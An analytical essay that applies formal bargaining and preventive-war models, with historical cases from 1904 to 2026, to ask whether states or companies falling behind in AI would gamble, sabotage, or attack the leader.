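In the model in *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), an incumbent may gamble even when everyone is fully informed. The outcome of a conflict ranges from 0 (total defeat) to 1 (total victory). Each of the incumbent's *n* supporters stays loyal with probability *s*, which rises with the outcome and, in the simplest case, equals it. The incumbent cares only about staying in office, and does so if at least half the supporters are loyal.

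If the supporters decide independently, the number who stay loyal follows roughly a bell curve around *ns*. Goemans and Fey approximate the incumbent's chance of survival as

chance of keeping office ≈ Φ[√*n*(*s* − 1/2)]

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Φ(0) is one half, so an incumbent with *s* = 0.50 has an even chance. The √*n* appears because luck averages out in a large group. With many supporters, even a small shortfall in *s* makes removal very likely.

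The incumbent can also replace the expected outcome with a gamble that has the same average. A general might do this by moving troops from one part of the front to attack at another, which makes both a breakthrough and a collapse more likely. The table applies the formula to 200 supporters.

| Support expected (*s*) | Survival if the incumbent accepts the expected outcome | Survival with an even gamble between 0.10 better and 0.10 worse | Survival with the best gamble that has the same average |
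|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 4% | 46% |
| 0.40 | 8% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 0.60 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

At 0.40, an incumbent who accepts the expected outcome has an 8 per cent chance of survival. An even gamble between 0.30 and 0.50 raises that to 25 per cent, because success lifts the chance to one half and failure loses only the small chance the incumbent already had. At 0.60 the same reasoning favours caution, since an even gamble between 0.50 and 0.70 would cut the chance of survival from 92 per cent to 75 per cent.

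Goemans and Fey's approximation makes the number of loyal supporters vary about twice as much as it would. The exact figures at 0.40 are about 0.3 per cent without the gamble and 26 per cent with it, so the incentive to gamble is stronger than the table shows.

So far the gamble has been no worse for the country than the expected outcome, but the incumbent would also accept a worse one, which is gambling for resurrection in the full sense. By the approximate formula, a gamble between 0.30 and 0.50 improves the incumbent's chances of staying in office even if it succeeds only 16 per cent of the time, although the average outcome then falls from 0.40 to about 0.33.

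In Goemans and Fey's model, this pattern of risk-taking arises because a leader needs only half the supporters to stay in office. It resembles the pattern in prospect theory, but it involves no psychological bias, since the leader judges the odds correctly. The two theories therefore disagree about a leader who is secure in office while the country falls behind. Prospect theory allows that leader to gamble to avoid a loss, whereas in Goemans and Fey's model the leader would have no reason to.

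In the table, whether a wider gap makes an incumbent reckless or resigned depends on the size of the gambles available. If only modest gambles are available, the incentive is strong just below the line and almost disappears further down. An incumbent at 0.20 gains only a tenth of a percentage point from the modest gamble and has little reason to take it, especially if gambling has any other drawback. If there is no limit on the size of the gamble, even a very weak incumbent has a gamble worth trying. At 0.40, the best gamble offers a 65 per cent chance of an outcome of 0.61 and a 35 per cent chance of total defeat. The model's incumbent cares only about office, so the size of the defeat makes no difference once removal is certain.

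By this argument, a government far behind in AI would ignore small risks that could not keep it in power and consider only very large ones. A widening gap matters mainly if it makes the government likely to lose power. A government whose supporters stayed loyal could fall steadily further behind without gambling, and another might gamble over a small, stable gap that had become a domestic scandal.

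### When the stronger side can buy off the gamble

Goemans and Fey then model bargaining between two governments. The stronger government can offer a settlement, and the weaker one can accept it or gamble. The stronger side is comfortable and dislikes risk, so it would concede something to prevent the gamble, but not so much that its own incumbent loses office.

Suppose the stronger side's incumbent needs half of what is at stake to have an even chance of survival. If the weaker side's incumbent needs only a third, some division satisfies both sets of supporters, and Goemans and Fey prove that the two sides settle when the number of supporters is large. If the weaker side's incumbent needs two-thirds, no division is enough for both. The stronger side then makes an offer it knows the other will refuse, and the gamble goes ahead even though both governments foresaw it.

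The same reasoning applies to a settlement over AI. If Washington and Beijing had each persuaded their supporters that only first place was acceptable, neither could safely accept second. But if the Chinese government needed only rising living standards and security from attack, the United States could offer enough while keeping its lead. The state behind would still have to believe that the state ahead would keep its promises, a commitment problem that this model leaves out.

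### Germany's submarines, 1917

Goemans and Fey's main example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships around Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. The campaign brought the United States into the First World War against Germany, as German leaders had expected it probably would.

By the end of 1916 Germany's prospects were poor. Its major attack on the French at Verdun had failed, and Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war dragged on. On 12 December Germany proposed peace talks without stating any terms, and six days later President Woodrow Wilson asked each side what it wanted. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The guarantees included ending the Prussian military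 caste's power, so the terms threatened Germany's rulers as well as its conquests. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse, and they were confident of winning eventually. On 28 December the cabinet learned that Germany was likely to begin an unrestricted submarine campaign in the spring.

Germany's rulers believed they needed far more than a draw. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the state would not share power with them. These rulers hoped to repay the working class for its sacrifices with conquered land, and to make the enemy pay for the war so they would not have to raise taxes. Many of them feared that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. The British government could instead reward its people by extending the vote. It was already preparing to do so,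 and an act of 1918 more than doubled the electorate.

Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the submarine campaign because he saw it as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power. Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, had warned in August 1916 that he expected only catastrophe from it. Germany had tried similar campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and had stopped each time when neutral countries, above all the United States, protested. Germany's ambassador in Washington repeatedly warned that another attempt would mean war.

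The military commanders played down this danger when they spoke to politicians. On 8 January, Hindenburg was franker with Ludendorff and the naval chief of staff, Henning von Holtzendorff: "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions." The navy hoped to weaken Britain so badly that it would negotiate before American forces could make a difference. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what he expected to happen by autumn if Germany did not use its submarines and had to beg for peace.

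The Kaiser approved the campaign the next day, and Bethmann Hollweg no longer opposed it. A member of parliament had written in his diary in December that the chancellor would lose his post unless he gave way. The campaign began on 1 February, and the submarines soon sank American ships. Newspapers then published a telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, Germany's foreign minister, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and on 2 April Wilson asked Congress to declare war. The submarines did great damage, but Britain held out, and American troops reached France in large numbers in 1918. By that November, Germany had lost the war and the monarchy had fallen.

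The case fits the model well because both sides understood the gamble, and Britain preferred to face it rather than offer terms that would have prevented it. Goemans and Fey also reject the idea that Germany was trying to signal its resolve, since it had already done so twice.

It is harder to show that the campaign was a bad bet for Germany as a whole. In December Holtzendorff had predicted that the submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months. If the generals believed him, they may have thought the campaign was the country's best option as well as their own. Ludendorff, at least, had doubts, because he said privately that he expected only to make Britain ready for a sensible peace, not to bring it to its knees. But the admirals' answer to Bethmann Hollweg fits either account, because it shows only that they thought the alternative was terrible.

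The stronger evidence is that Germany's rulers feared a peace without conquests would end their own power, though another two years of war may have been worse for most Germans than such a peace. This evidence is limited because Lloyd George was offering harsher terms. Goemans and Fey chose the case to illustrate the model and say that it cannot replace a test on many wars.

### Which governments gamble

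A defeated ruler may fear more than removal from office. Goemans and Fey suggest that a model could also include what happens to the incumbent afterwards, which may be much worse after a total defeat than after a modest one. Goemans had already based an argument about regimes on this point in *War and Punishment* (2000), using statistics and the histories of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War.

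After a modest defeat in war, a democratic government may lose the next election, but its members are usually safe. A disastrous defeat could bring them worse punishment, so they have reason to end a losing war early. A dictator can often survive a modest defeat by repressing opponents, but a disaster might destroy the means of repression, so dictators should also stop early. The governments that gamble fall between these two types. They exclude much of the population from power but cannot repress it fully, and their rulers may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. A worse defeat would add little to that punishment, so they have reason to keep fighting for a chance of winning. Germany had such a government in 1917, with an elected parliament that did not control the monarchy or the army.

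Later research supports the emphasis on punishment more clearly than the idea that insecure leaders are aggressive. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), they found that leaders who feared a coup or revolt were more inclined to start conflicts, while those who feared ordinary removal, such as an election defeat, were not. Alexandre Debs and Goemans argued in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010) that leaders can concede more when the result of a dispute has little effect on their hold on office and when losing office is not dangerous. They found that this helped predict which kinds of non-democratic government became involved in wars.

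These studies concern wars and crises, where defeat is usually obvious and the people who might punish a leader for it are paying attention. Neither may be true when a government falls behind in a technology.

### Whether falling behind in AI threatens anyone's office

The argument applies to AI only if people who can remove the government notice that the country is behind. Ordinary citizens can easily miss a lag of several months in the best models, especially in China, because leading American chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are not officially available there. Senior officials and generals know more. A wider public would notice if the leading country used AI to win a war quickly, or if its economy grew much faster for several years.

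These people must also blame the government. Sarah Croco's *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) found that leaders suffer for losing a war mainly when they share responsibility for starting it. By analogy, a government that had promised to win the AI race would be more exposed to blame than one that had inherited a weak position. Beijing set its 2030 AI goal under Xi Jinping, who is still in power, so it could not easily blame a predecessor. It could blame American chip controls instead. Doing so might direct public anger at the United States and make China's progress despite the controls look like an achievement.

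The gamble must also be able to win supporters back quickly enough to keep the leader in power. A crash programme to build data centres and chip factories may take years. Sabotaging an American laboratory could slow the United States, but a government that kept the sabotage secret could not take public credit for it. A government trying to impress its supporters would prefer something visible, such as a dramatic product launch or a confrontation over Taiwan. A gamble prompted by falling behind in AI might therefore take place in another field and do nothing to narrow the gap.

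Finally, a government has reason to gamble only if it has no safer way to keep its supporters. Britain's government kept its supporters by extending the vote, whereas Germany's hoped to do so through conquest. A government behind in AI could offer better pensions or growth in other industries, or emphasize the use of AI in factories instead of the most advanced models. If any of these is enough, being behind does not threaten its hold on office.

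#### A one-party state

China meets some of these conditions among its elite and few of them among the public. The Communist Party's Central Committee has about 200 full members, close to the number in the table, but the Politburo, which has far more influence over who rules, has about two dozen. With 24 supporters and *s* = 0.40, the formula gives a leader a 31 per cent chance of survival without the gamble and 33 per cent with it, so the leader has hardly any reason to take the risk. The formula also assumes that supporters decide independently. Members of a ruling party watch one another and may desert together or not at all, so even the Central Committee could behave like a much smaller group.

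Goemans's argument also suggests that a government with China's means of repression should be able to survive second place in AI, and that a failed attack on Taiwan or a nuclear crisis would endanger it more. Chinese leaders could become more willing to take those risks if they came to believe that second place would itself end party rule. Germany's rulers faced a similar prospect when Lloyd George demanded the removal of their military caste. An American government that spoke of using superintelligence to change China's political system would add to this fear among Chinese leaders, while a credible promise of non-interference, as in Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain, would reduce it.

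#### An elected government

In a democracy, more people can remove the government, and leaders know the deadline in advance. If China overtook the United States in AI, an American president facing an election might approve a system before its developers had finished testing it, hoping to show results by election day. Voters would find it hard to judge the risk, as Downs and Rocke argue, and an accident might happen only after the vote.

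The danger would be limited because voters seldom choose a government based on its record in a single technology, and most democracies are already behind in AI without any sign that this threatens their governments. A defeated president also normally retires in comfort. The incentive to gamble can therefore explain a rushed announcement or a careless deployment, but it is a much weaker explanation for a missile strike.

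#### The head of a failing laboratory

The closest parallel to the bank is an AI company that is running out of money because its models have fallen behind. Its chief executive can sell the company, copy its rivals, or release a powerful system with little testing. If the release succeeds, it might bring in new investors. If the system causes more harm than the company can pay for, bankruptcy limits the shareholders' losses and the victims bear the rest. The chief executive may lose the job either way.

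The evidence from banks suggests that many executives would still cut costs and reduce risk. Ben-David and colleagues list several possible reasons for this caution, including regulation, the value of a bank's licence and managers' concern for their own positions. An AI company may have valuable staff and a reputation to protect, which would encourage similar caution. However, American regulators can close a failing bank but have no comparable power over a failing AI developer.

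State support could weaken the restraint further. Officials who spent heavily on a national AI champion might keep funding it after it fell behind, much as the thrift regulators let insolvent lenders stay open. The laboratory would then have more time and public money to gamble with, even if the country's political leaders felt secure.

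## Windows of vulnerability: attacking before the balance worsens

A government that is secure at home, judges the odds correctly and has no taste for risk can still choose war because it expects to be much weaker later. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is, or soon will be, exposed to a rival whose relative power is rising. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop that rival from becoming stronger.

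Fear of decline doesn't explain a preventive attack by itself, because war wastes resources that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. Both know this before they fight, so the puzzle is why they don't agree on such a split.

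A taste for risk does not solve the puzzle. Fearon assumed that states are risk-averse or risk-neutral, but Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that even states that like to gamble should prefer a free gamble to a costly one. They could toss a coin for the $100 and save the $40.

Fearon thinks rational states fail to reach a peaceful bargain for two main reasons. The first is that they may have secrets about their strength and a motive to bluff. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew its army was better than the Russians believed, but explaining how it expected to win would have spoiled the plan. The second is that one state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a bargain, so states may fight even when they agree completely about who would win.

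### Why the rising state's promise fails

The commitment problem here is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. The declining state could fight now and secure a good share of what is in dispute, so the rising state must offer at least as much to dissuade it. But the rising state can hand over only what is available today. It has to provide the rest later, when it will be strong enough to break the deal and no court can enforce it.

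Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no invasion. It need not think the rival malicious, since almost any government would ask for more when it could get more. The Chinese government might therefore be sure that the United States would never attack it and still fear the terms Washington could later impose over Taiwan or trade. The promise of non-interference in Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain is weak for this reason, even if the Americans who make it are sincere.

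One remedy is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon cites the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The leader in AI could similarly share chips or model weights, or accept limits on its own computing power. Sharing the medicines and economic growth that AI produces would be weaker compensation, because the leader could later cut rivals off. But sharing chips would shrink the lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want.

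In *Preventive War*, Levy distinguishes preventive attack from pre-emption. A state pre-empts when it believes an attack on it is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. A state acts preventively when it expects no imminent attack but wants to stop a change in the balance of power. China would be pre-empting if it struck because an American cyberattack seemed hours away, but acting preventively if it struck because the United States might be able to use AI to dominate it in two years.

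Pre-emption can also prevent a bargain. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but could each safely shoot the other in the back. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if its rival does. No settlement is stable if the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 20 per cent of the stake. Powell traces this to the same mechanism as preventive war, because a state that waits lets its rival strike first and so immediately weakens itself. Fearon doubts that leaders have often reasoned this way and thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

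### A condition for attack

Suppose two states are dividing something that yields a benefit worth 1 every year. Let *F* be the total weight the laggard gives to all later years. If it values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, *F* is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9.

If the laggard attacks now, it expects to win a share *p*₁ of this year's stake and of every later one, and it pays a cost *c*:

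value of attacking = *p*₁ + *Fp*₁ − *c*

If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole of this year's stake. The leader cannot bind itself after that, so the laggard expects only the share *p*₂ that its reduced strength will earn:

value of waiting = 1 + *Fp*₂

The laggard attacks if the first value is greater than the second, which means

*F*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > (1 − *p*₁) + *c*

The left side is what the laggard would lose in later years by letting the balance shift. The right side is what it would lose by fighting, which is the part of this year's stake that the leader could have conceded plus the cost of the war. The table uses *F* = 9, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 10.

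| Share if it fights now (*p*₁) | Share after the shift (*p*₂) | Future loss from waiting | Concession forgone today | Attacks if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.85 | never attacks |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | never attacks |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

A laggard that could win 50 per cent of the stake today but expects to be left with 10 per cent will accept a war that costs up to 31 per cent of the stake. If its share has already fallen to 15 per cent and will fall only to 10 per cent, it will not attack even if war costs nothing. The motive to attack comes from expected further decline, and it fades once the state is weak. It fades less if the state expects to lose everything, as the last row shows, so a leader can revive the motive by threatening a weak rival's survival.

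This condition simplifies Powell's result by assuming a single shift that both sides foresee exactly. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could each secure by fighting. In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the stake. If the states are very patient and war destroys a fifth of the stake, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half the stake, no fall is large enough to make it attack.

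A slower decline gives the leader more time to compensate the laggard. Suppose the laggard's share falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over four years instead of one, and the leader concedes everything in dispute until the fall is complete. Waiting is then worth about 4.1 to the laggard instead of 1.9, and it attacks only if war costs less than about 0.9. Assuming full concessions gives the best case for peace, because the leader would be tempted to concede less each year as the laggard's threat to fight weakened.

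#### What the condition implies for AI

The condition does not include the size of the gap in AI. The share *p*₁ depends on everything the laggard could use in a war, including its missiles and nuclear weapons, so a state can be far behind in AI and still have a lot to gain by fighting. The most dangerous time would come after the laggard concludes that AI will transform the balance of power but before the leader turns its AI into military strength. Later, the laggard's prospects in a war would already have fallen and it would have less to protect.

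Doubt about AI considerably weakens the motive to attack. Suppose the laggard sees only a 20 per cent chance that the leader's AI will cut the laggard's share from 0.5 to 0.1, and expects no change otherwise. Its expected share after the shift is then 0.42, and it attacks only if war costs less than 0.22, about 2 per cent of everything in dispute. A government that agrees with Arbel and Tokson that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lasting lead would have almost no reason for a preventive war.

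Nuclear weapons weaken a lagging state's motive to attack early because they make war more destructive now and may limit how much the state would lose later. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) describes Joshua Shifrinson's theory that rising states prey less on declining states that can still hurt them badly. China would no longer count on its nuclear forces to limit its later losses if it came to believe that American AI could find and destroy them.

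### Germany in 1914

Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe in 1914, but its leaders expected Russia to outgrow it. Russia had recovered quickly from its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905. Zelikow (2019) recounts in *Decline or Renewal?* that Russia began a military expansion in 1912 and planned to complete it in 1917. German generals believed they could beat Russia for years to come if it fought without its ally France. But according to Levy, they feared that by 1917 they might be unable to win a war against both.

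On 7 July 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg and his aide Kurt Riezler discussed their worry that Russia's military power was growing rapidly while Austria was becoming weaker, according to Riezler's diary, which Zelikow quotes. Germany had just promised to support its ally, Austria-Hungary, against Serbia after the assassination of the Austrian archduke.

A bargain would have had to restrain Russia after it grew stronger. Fearon suggests that Russian leaders might have wanted to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, since this could have removed a reason to attack Russia. But everyone would have known that Russia could break the promise once Austria was too weak to object, so there was little point in making it.

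Historians disagree about how much this fear explains. Levy follows the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that German leaders wanted war but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. Zelikow thinks that Bethmann Hollweg was not planning a preventive war in early July and was only trying, carelessly, to support an ally. Fearon takes a position between them. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands, so fear of decline was not the only cause of the war, but it made them much more willing to risk one. This reading fits both the diary and that initial hope.

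Germany had also passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when Russia was losing a war in Asia and facing a revolution at home but was likely to recover. By the condition above, that was a good time to attack, yet Germany stayed at peace for another nine years.

Germany is an imperfect parallel for a state behind in AI because it was still militarily stronger than Russia and feared being overtaken. The United States would be in a similar position if China were about to pass it in AI.

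### Japan in 1941

Japan in 1941 is the better historical parallel for a state falling behind in AI. Levy observes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, and names Japan as an important exception.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil shipments. Japan had reserves for about two years, or less if it fought a major naval war. Meanwhile, the United States had begun an enormous shipbuilding programme. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American one in late 1941 but would be only about 30 per cent as large by 1944.

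The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. If Japan agreed, it might get its oil back, but Washington could cut off the supply again whenever it wanted something else, and by then Japan would be less able to resist. Japan's leaders chose to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. They hoped to fortify the western Pacific and fight until the Americans settled for a compromise. They did not expect to conquer the United States. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned that he could promise success only for the first six months or a year.

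The political scientist Dale Copeland explains Japan's decision to attack as a desperate act of preventive war. He argues, and Levy agrees, that Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline after other countries restricted trade during the Depression and threatened to cut off the resources Japan needed. Levy also cites the attack as an example of risk-seeking under expected loss, but the decision alone does not show whether Japan's leaders had a taste for risk or only bad options. Domestic politics may also have contributed. Powell shows that a ruling faction can prefer war to a good settlement if peace would weaken its hold on power, and Japan's army had staked its position on the war in China.

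Japan's 1941 attack on the United States supports the idea that the direction of change in the balance of power matters more than the size of the gap. The American economy had been several times larger than Japan's for decades, and Japan had not attacked. By late 1941, Japan was running out of oil and knew how quickly the naval balance would worsen.

American limits on chip sales to China resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, since in both cases the stronger country withheld something the weaker one could not easily replace. But Japan's fleet could not sail without oil, so the embargo set a deadline. Chip controls slow the growth of Chinese AI without disabling the ships and missiles that China already has. China would also have to fear nuclear retaliation, which Japan did not in 1941. Chip controls therefore create a weaker motive for war than the embargo did, unless Beijing comes to believe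 that falling behind in AI will soon make its existing forces useless.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce its first bomb or build up an arsenal. Levy treats crossing the nuclear threshold as the clearest example of a limited shift in power that can trigger a preventive strike. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

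| State considering an attack | Target | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | 1949–1954 | Debated preventive war but did not attack |
| United States | China | 1963–1964 | Studied a strike but did not attack |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Hinted at a strike but did not attack |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Bombed the Osirak reactor |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Prepared options for a strike, then negotiated |
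| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Bombed a reactor |
| Israel and the United States | Iran | 2025 and 2026 | Bombed nuclear sites in 2025 and attacked again in 2026 |

States considering an attack usually held back when the target was a large country or could do terrible damage in return. North Korea had no usable nuclear weapon in 1994, but its artillery could have shelled Seoul. Iraq, which Israel attacked in 1981, was already at war with Iran and did not strike back. Iran is the main recent exception, because it was attacked even though it had many missiles, which it then used. The American Mind describes the 2026 bombing as an attempt at regime change, which goes well beyond delaying a weapons programme.

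A strike must also delay the target long enough to justify the risk. Levy notes that the benefit may be too brief if the target can rebuild within a few years. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack had made Iraq's leaders more determined to get a bomb.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs and serious plans to attack them from 1941 to 2000. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. A shift in capability therefore seems to matter more when the declining state already fears its rival.

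American leaders also worried about the cost of deterring an attack indefinitely. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about maintaining forces strong enough to deter the Soviet Union. Eisenhower feared that if this expense never ended, it might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell draws from this a separate reason for war, since fighting once may seem cheaper than arming forever. An AI race that both sides expected to be endless could create the same temptation, though Eisenhower chose to keep paying for deterrence.

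In every case in the table, the state considering an attack was ahead in nuclear technology and wanted to stop another from catching up. These cases are good evidence about how a leading state behaves when its lead is shrinking, but much weaker evidence about a state that is behind and might attack the leading one.

### The Soviet crash programme, 1945–1949

The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons when the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Within two weeks, Joseph Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the scientific work. Spies in the American project, especially Klaus Fuchs, supplied detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

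The Soviet nuclear programme took large risks with people and the environment. It used prison labour on a vast scale, exposed many workers to dangerous radiation, and poured radioactive waste into the Techa river. The equivalent in AI would be a state that steals from the leader and neglects safety to catch up, but does not attack it.

The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It would have had to submit to inspections and give up its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs until the system was working. Stalin had little reason to trust that they would then disarm. A Chinese government would face a similar commitment problem if Washington offered it a share of AI's benefits in return for giving up the race.

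The condition helps explain why Stalin did not attack. A laggard that expects to recover has a reason to avoid war in the meantime, and Soviet leaders expected to build their own bomb within several years, so waiting would probably leave them better off than fighting immediately. The American stockpile was also small at first, about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army in Europe could threaten America's allies in return.

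Inability may explain Soviet restraint just as well, since the Soviet Union could not easily have struck the American plants in Tennessee and Washington State. Being behind did not make Stalin cautious about everything. In June 1948, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, he took a serious risk by blockading West Berlin. But he kept the confrontation short of war, avoided shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city, and ended the blockade the following May.

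### How often declining powers attack

Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Richard Ned Lebow was sceptical in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), and Germany's inaction in 1905 shows why. Scholars who look for fear of decline before wars will usually find it, because leaders often worry about the future. They also need to count the occasions when leaders had the same fear and did not attack.

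Copeland argues more narrowly in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a dominant military power expecting a deep and lasting decline is the state most likely to start or risk a major war. This fits the idea that preventive war benefits a state only while it is still strong. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that windows can also make war more likely by hurrying diplomacy, since a declining state has less time to negotiate and less confidence that its rival will keep an agreement.

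Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* instead finds that the most aggressive states are rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony. Imperial Germany is one of Lebow's examples, but Copeland counts it as a power that feared decline. Both descriptions are partly true, because Germany had been overtaking Britain economically while fearing that Russia would overtake it militarily. The result of a historical count can therefore depend on which rival the scholar compares Germany with.

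The broadest evidence for resignation comes from *Graceful Decline?* by MacDonald and Parent (2011). They found 18 cases between 1870 and the time of the study in which a great power lost a place in the ranking by share of economic output and did not regain it for at least five years.

*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary, reports that between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched, or cut back their commitments. In one to four cases, war broke out near the time of the change in rank. Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Their military spending grew by 2.2 per cent over five years, against 8.4 per cent for powers that were not declining. Six of the 15 that retrenched later regained their rank, while none of the others did.

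The faster a state declined, the more it cut back and relied on allies. If rapid decline usually made states reckless, the opposite should have happened. This pattern also suggests that states can respond sensibly to a gap that opens quickly, at least when the loss is economic and their survival is not in doubt.

The choice of cases limits how far this result applies to AI. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) reviewed MacDonald and Parent's later book, which counts 16 cases instead of 18. Britain was the declining state in six and Germany the rising state in eight, so the pattern may partly reflect how those two countries behaved. The review also argues that losing first place matters more than slipping from third to fifth, because the leading state sets the rules. A state that sees AI as a contest for permanent dominance may react more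 strongly than one that has dropped a place in the economic rankings.

Zelikow objects that economic rankings miss what leaders believed. The rankings leave out Germany's fear of Russia before 1914, because Germany had not fallen in them. They also miss China's troubles under Mao Zedong. During the famine and industrial failure of the Great Leap Forward, Mao responded to decline by breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. After the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, he responded by improving relations with the United States to reduce the danger to China. Zelikow would choose cases by looking for national debates about decline, but he expects a larger set of cases would still support MacDonald and Parent's main argument.

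Zelikow's example of Germany points to another difficulty. MacDonald and Parent mostly observe states that have already lost rank, whereas the window argument concerns states that expect to lose power and still have time to act. By the condition above, many of the declining states in the count may already have been too weak to benefit from war. The restraint of these states is evidence that weak states often resign themselves to their position, but it does not show what they would have done a few years earlier.

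The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies Graham Allison's book *Destined for War*, gives a very different count. It lists 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Allison starts with dangerous rivalries, while MacDonald and Parent include any great power that lost rank, so the two figures measure different risks. Allison's figure also does not show who started each war or whether fear of decline was the reason.

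Statistical tests have produced mixed results. Douglas Lemke found little support for the preventive motive in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003). In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to measure the shifts in power that states could have expected, and found that larger expected shifts made preventive war more likely. Their approach is closer to the theory, but researchers must infer expectations that leaders may not have held.

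Levy points out that standard measures of national power, such as population and army size, miss sudden changes caused by a new railway, an arms sale or a technological breakthrough. For example, Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because it feared the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, and these measures would not have shown that change in advance. They would also miss a breakthrough in AI, especially one that the leading state kept secret.

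## Preventive attack and sabotage against a leading AI project

Fear of decline gives a state behind in AI a motive to stop the leader. That motive leads to an attack on the leader's AI project only if five premises hold:

1. The leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The laggard will believe this while it can still act.
3. An attack would delay the leader long enough to matter.
4. The laggard can bear the retaliation it expects.
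5. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint.

The laggard need not be certain of any of them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Multiplying the three probabilities gives *b*, the danger the laggard sees in waiting. Suppose an attack would remove a share *r* of that danger. If domination would cost the laggard *L*, and attacking has an expected cost of *C*, a risk-neutral laggard attacks when

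*b* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The table applies this to some invented probabilities.

| Laggard's view | Advantage is possible | Leader will get it | Leader would use it | Share of danger an attack removes | Attacks if the expected cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% of *L* |
| Convinced, but the project is hard to damage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% of *L* |
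| Doubtful | 50% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 4.5% of *L* |
| Doubtful and partly reassured | 50% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 1.8% of *L* |

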